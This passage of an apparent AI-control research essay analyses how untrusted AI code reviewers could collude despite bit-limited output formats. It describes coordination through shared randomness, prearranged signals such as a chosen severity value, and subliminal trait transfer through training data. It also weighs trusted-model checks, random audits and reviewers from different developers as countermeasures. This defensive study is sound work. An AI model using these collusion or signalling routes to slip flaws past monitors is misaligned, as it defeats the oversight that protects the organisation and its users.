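Dwork and colleagues also show how weak the guarantee would be if it came from mutual information. If an event has probability δ when the output is unrelated to the data, k bits of mutual information can still raise its probability to

$$\frac{k}{2\log_2(1/\delta)}$$

For the 40-bit password and 10.6 bits, that is 13%, compared with 1.4 in a billion for a format with 1,500 outputs.

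### Acting together without messages

These bounds limit how much information one component can pass to another, but components can act together without communicating. Two copies of a model that receive the same input and the same random seed will write the same review, apart from rounding errors. If training has left both with a tendency to approve a certain kind of flaw, both will approve it, even if the channel between them has zero capacity.

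*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) works out how much communication various patterns of joint behaviour require. If all the components are free to choose their actions and share a source of randomness, they can produce any joint pattern without communicating. The shared source might be a time stamp that each uses as a seed. AI reviewers may likewise share the date, a ticket number and the text of the change.

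Components may need very little shared randomness to coordinate. Suppose three components must each pick a different file at random, without communicating. Cuff and colleagues show that the components never need more than about 4.8 bits of shared randomness per round, however many files there are.

Communication becomes necessary when something outside a component's control determines what another component should do. Call the outside fact X and the other component's action Y. Over a long series of actions, a component that knows X must send at least

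$$R \ge I(X;Y)$$

bits per action. If it can send nothing, and the other component has no other source of information about X, then Y must be independent of X.

This rate is enough to give the actions the right frequencies over time, even without shared randomness. Colluding models may want more than that, because an overseer could notice a pattern in the order of their actions. Making the whole sequence look random also takes I(X;Y) bits per action if the components share enough randomness. Without any, it takes

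$$C(X;Y) = \min_U I(X,Y;U)$$

where the minimum is over all variables U that make X and Y independent once U is known. This quantity is called Wyner's common information.

Cuff and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which one worker is given a random task and another must choose a different one. The same mathematics applies when an untrusted reviewer knows which of 50 files contains a flaw, and an inspector colluding with it must choose one file to open without having seen any.

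| What the inspector opens | Bits per change, with enough shared randomness | Bits per change, with none |
|---|---|---|
| Any file at random | 0 | 0 |
| A random file other than the flawed one | 0.029 | 1.97 |
| The flawed file | 5.64 | 5.64 |

With shared randomness, avoiding the flaw takes almost 200 times fewer bits than finding it, because a random choice already misses the flaw 49 times in 50. That ratio compares averages over long runs; for a single change, one bit is enough to avoid the flaw. A limit on bits is therefore much better at preventing a model from pointing someone to something specific than from steering them away from it.

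### Traits that spread through numbers

Models with a common origin can also influence each other through training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example, a model came to prefer owls after training only on number sequences generated by a model that already preferred them.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but numbers and separators, then trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then gave the student 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?" and collected 100 answers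 to each.

In one test, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect was fragile, since the share fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen during training.

A three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits. If each of the 10,000 replies contains ten such numbers, together they can carry up to about a million bits. Naming one of 1,000 animals takes only about 10 bits, so subliminal learning doesn't break any counting limit. It is worrying because a person reading the numbers would see nothing about wolves.

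The code reviewer's three short fields would add up to a million bits after about 95,000 reviews. The experiments don't show whether severities and file numbers can pass on traits as three-digit numbers do, but the bit count can't rule this out. A narrow format therefore gives little protection to an organisation that trains a model on its whole archive of reviews.

A teacher can also influence a student without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing examples by how well they agree with a biased teacher, then trains the student on the selected ones. An organisation that lets an untrusted model choose training data written by others therefore still has bits to count, because the model can pass information through its choices.

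### Why a common origin matters

Several explanations of subliminal learning depend on the teacher and student starting out alike. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling the teacher to love an animal works much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When they undid the change along that vector, more than half of the student's new behaviour disappeared. They argue that traits don't transfer between different models because the models represent concepts differently.

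*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns its bias into meaningless patterns. Only a student with the same internal structures can recover the bias from these patterns, so the two models must start from the same weights.

Newer experiments contradict the claim that a common origin is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in controlled ways. They compared each student with controls that had learned from numbers written by a model without the trait. The table gives their results for Pythia models, most of which have 160 million parameters. The last column is the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among the students that scored higher than every control.

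| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, two model families with different architectures. The largest increase among the pairs in the last row was 61.1 points, so a low median doesn't mean every pair is safe. But the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at language.

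Tang and colleagues found no such advantage for a shared base model when the student learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its text. In 13 of 30 cases, a teacher made from a different model passed on more of the trait than one made from the student's own base model. Full token probabilities carry far more bits than a sampled token, so an organisation counting bits shouldn't treat them as ordinary text.

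Putting the numbers in random order may not remove the trait either. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. This kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo.

Testing the student for the teacher's trait can miss some of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may become more likely to show a related trait instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the usual experiments use a teacher that loves an animal, so they can't show whether the student acquires that preference or only a tendency to mention the animal.

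### How far constrained decoding helps

Constrained decoding limits collusion most when the colluders need to pass information that the receiver doesn't have and can't guess. For example, if an accomplice needs detailed instructions on which of $2^{100}$ equally likely plans to follow, one output chosen from 1,500 possibilities is practically no help. Trusted software enforces the format, so the limit holds however capable the untrusted model is and however it encodes its message. The protection weakens as reviews accumulate, so it needs a cumulative budget. It also doesn't cover plans that the accomplice could work out without help.

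The argument against relying on a small count is that a lot of harmful collusion needs very few bits. One bad approval is enough to merge a flaw. A prearranged signal can be just as short because the colluders have already agreed on what it means. Suppose a severity of 7 is the signal for another model to approve the next change. A random severity would give that signal one time in ten, so multiplying by the ten possible severities gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. Copies that already behave alike can collude without a signal.

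Constrained decoding protects well against leaked secrets and detailed instructions but poorly against bad decisions. An organisation that relies on it to prevent them also needs other measures.

The software could merge a change only if a trusted model, judging independently, also approves it. If the trusted model misses 5% of serious flaws, at most 5% get through, whatever the untrusted reviewer does. The average number of harmful outputs in the earlier bound then falls from 1 to 0.05, because an approval from the untrusted reviewer is harmful only when the trusted model misses the flaw.

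The trusted model should reach its verdict before it sees the untrusted reviewer's, or the reviewer could influence it. The 5% also has to come from realistic flaws, because if another copy of the untrusted model wrote the change, it could choose the kind of flaw the trusted model usually misses.

A second untrusted model gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of flaws get past both, but if they are copies that miss the same flaws, 10% do. If they collude, every flaw can get through. Measuring each reviewer's error rate separately doesn't distinguish these cases, so the organisation also has to measure how often they miss the same flaw.

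Engineers could thoroughly check a random 10% of approved changes. The selection has to use random numbers that no untrusted model can see or predict. The reviewer's approvals are then independent of the selection, so the reviewer can't limit its bad approvals to changes that nobody will check.

If 10% of approvals are audited and the audits always find the flaw, 22 bad approvals give a 90% chance of catching at least one. If the audits find the flaw only half the time, it takes 45. Audits are therefore effective against a reviewer that misbehaves repeatedly, but a single disastrous approval has a 90% chance of escaping them, and an audit after the merge may come too late to prevent the damage.

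Using a model from another developer as the second reviewer makes shared blind spots less likely. It may also weaken subliminal learning if the second reviewer later trains on the untrusted model's reviews. The results for number sequences support this, but they come from small models and show a reduction without establishing an upper limit. Keeping the reviews out of training data is safer.

Two models with different origins can still communicate in ordinary language or respond to the same inputs. The organisation can remove dates, ticket numbers and other details that the reviewers don't need, but not the code itself. If an untrusted model wrote that code, the variable names it chose could serve as a signal to both reviewers.
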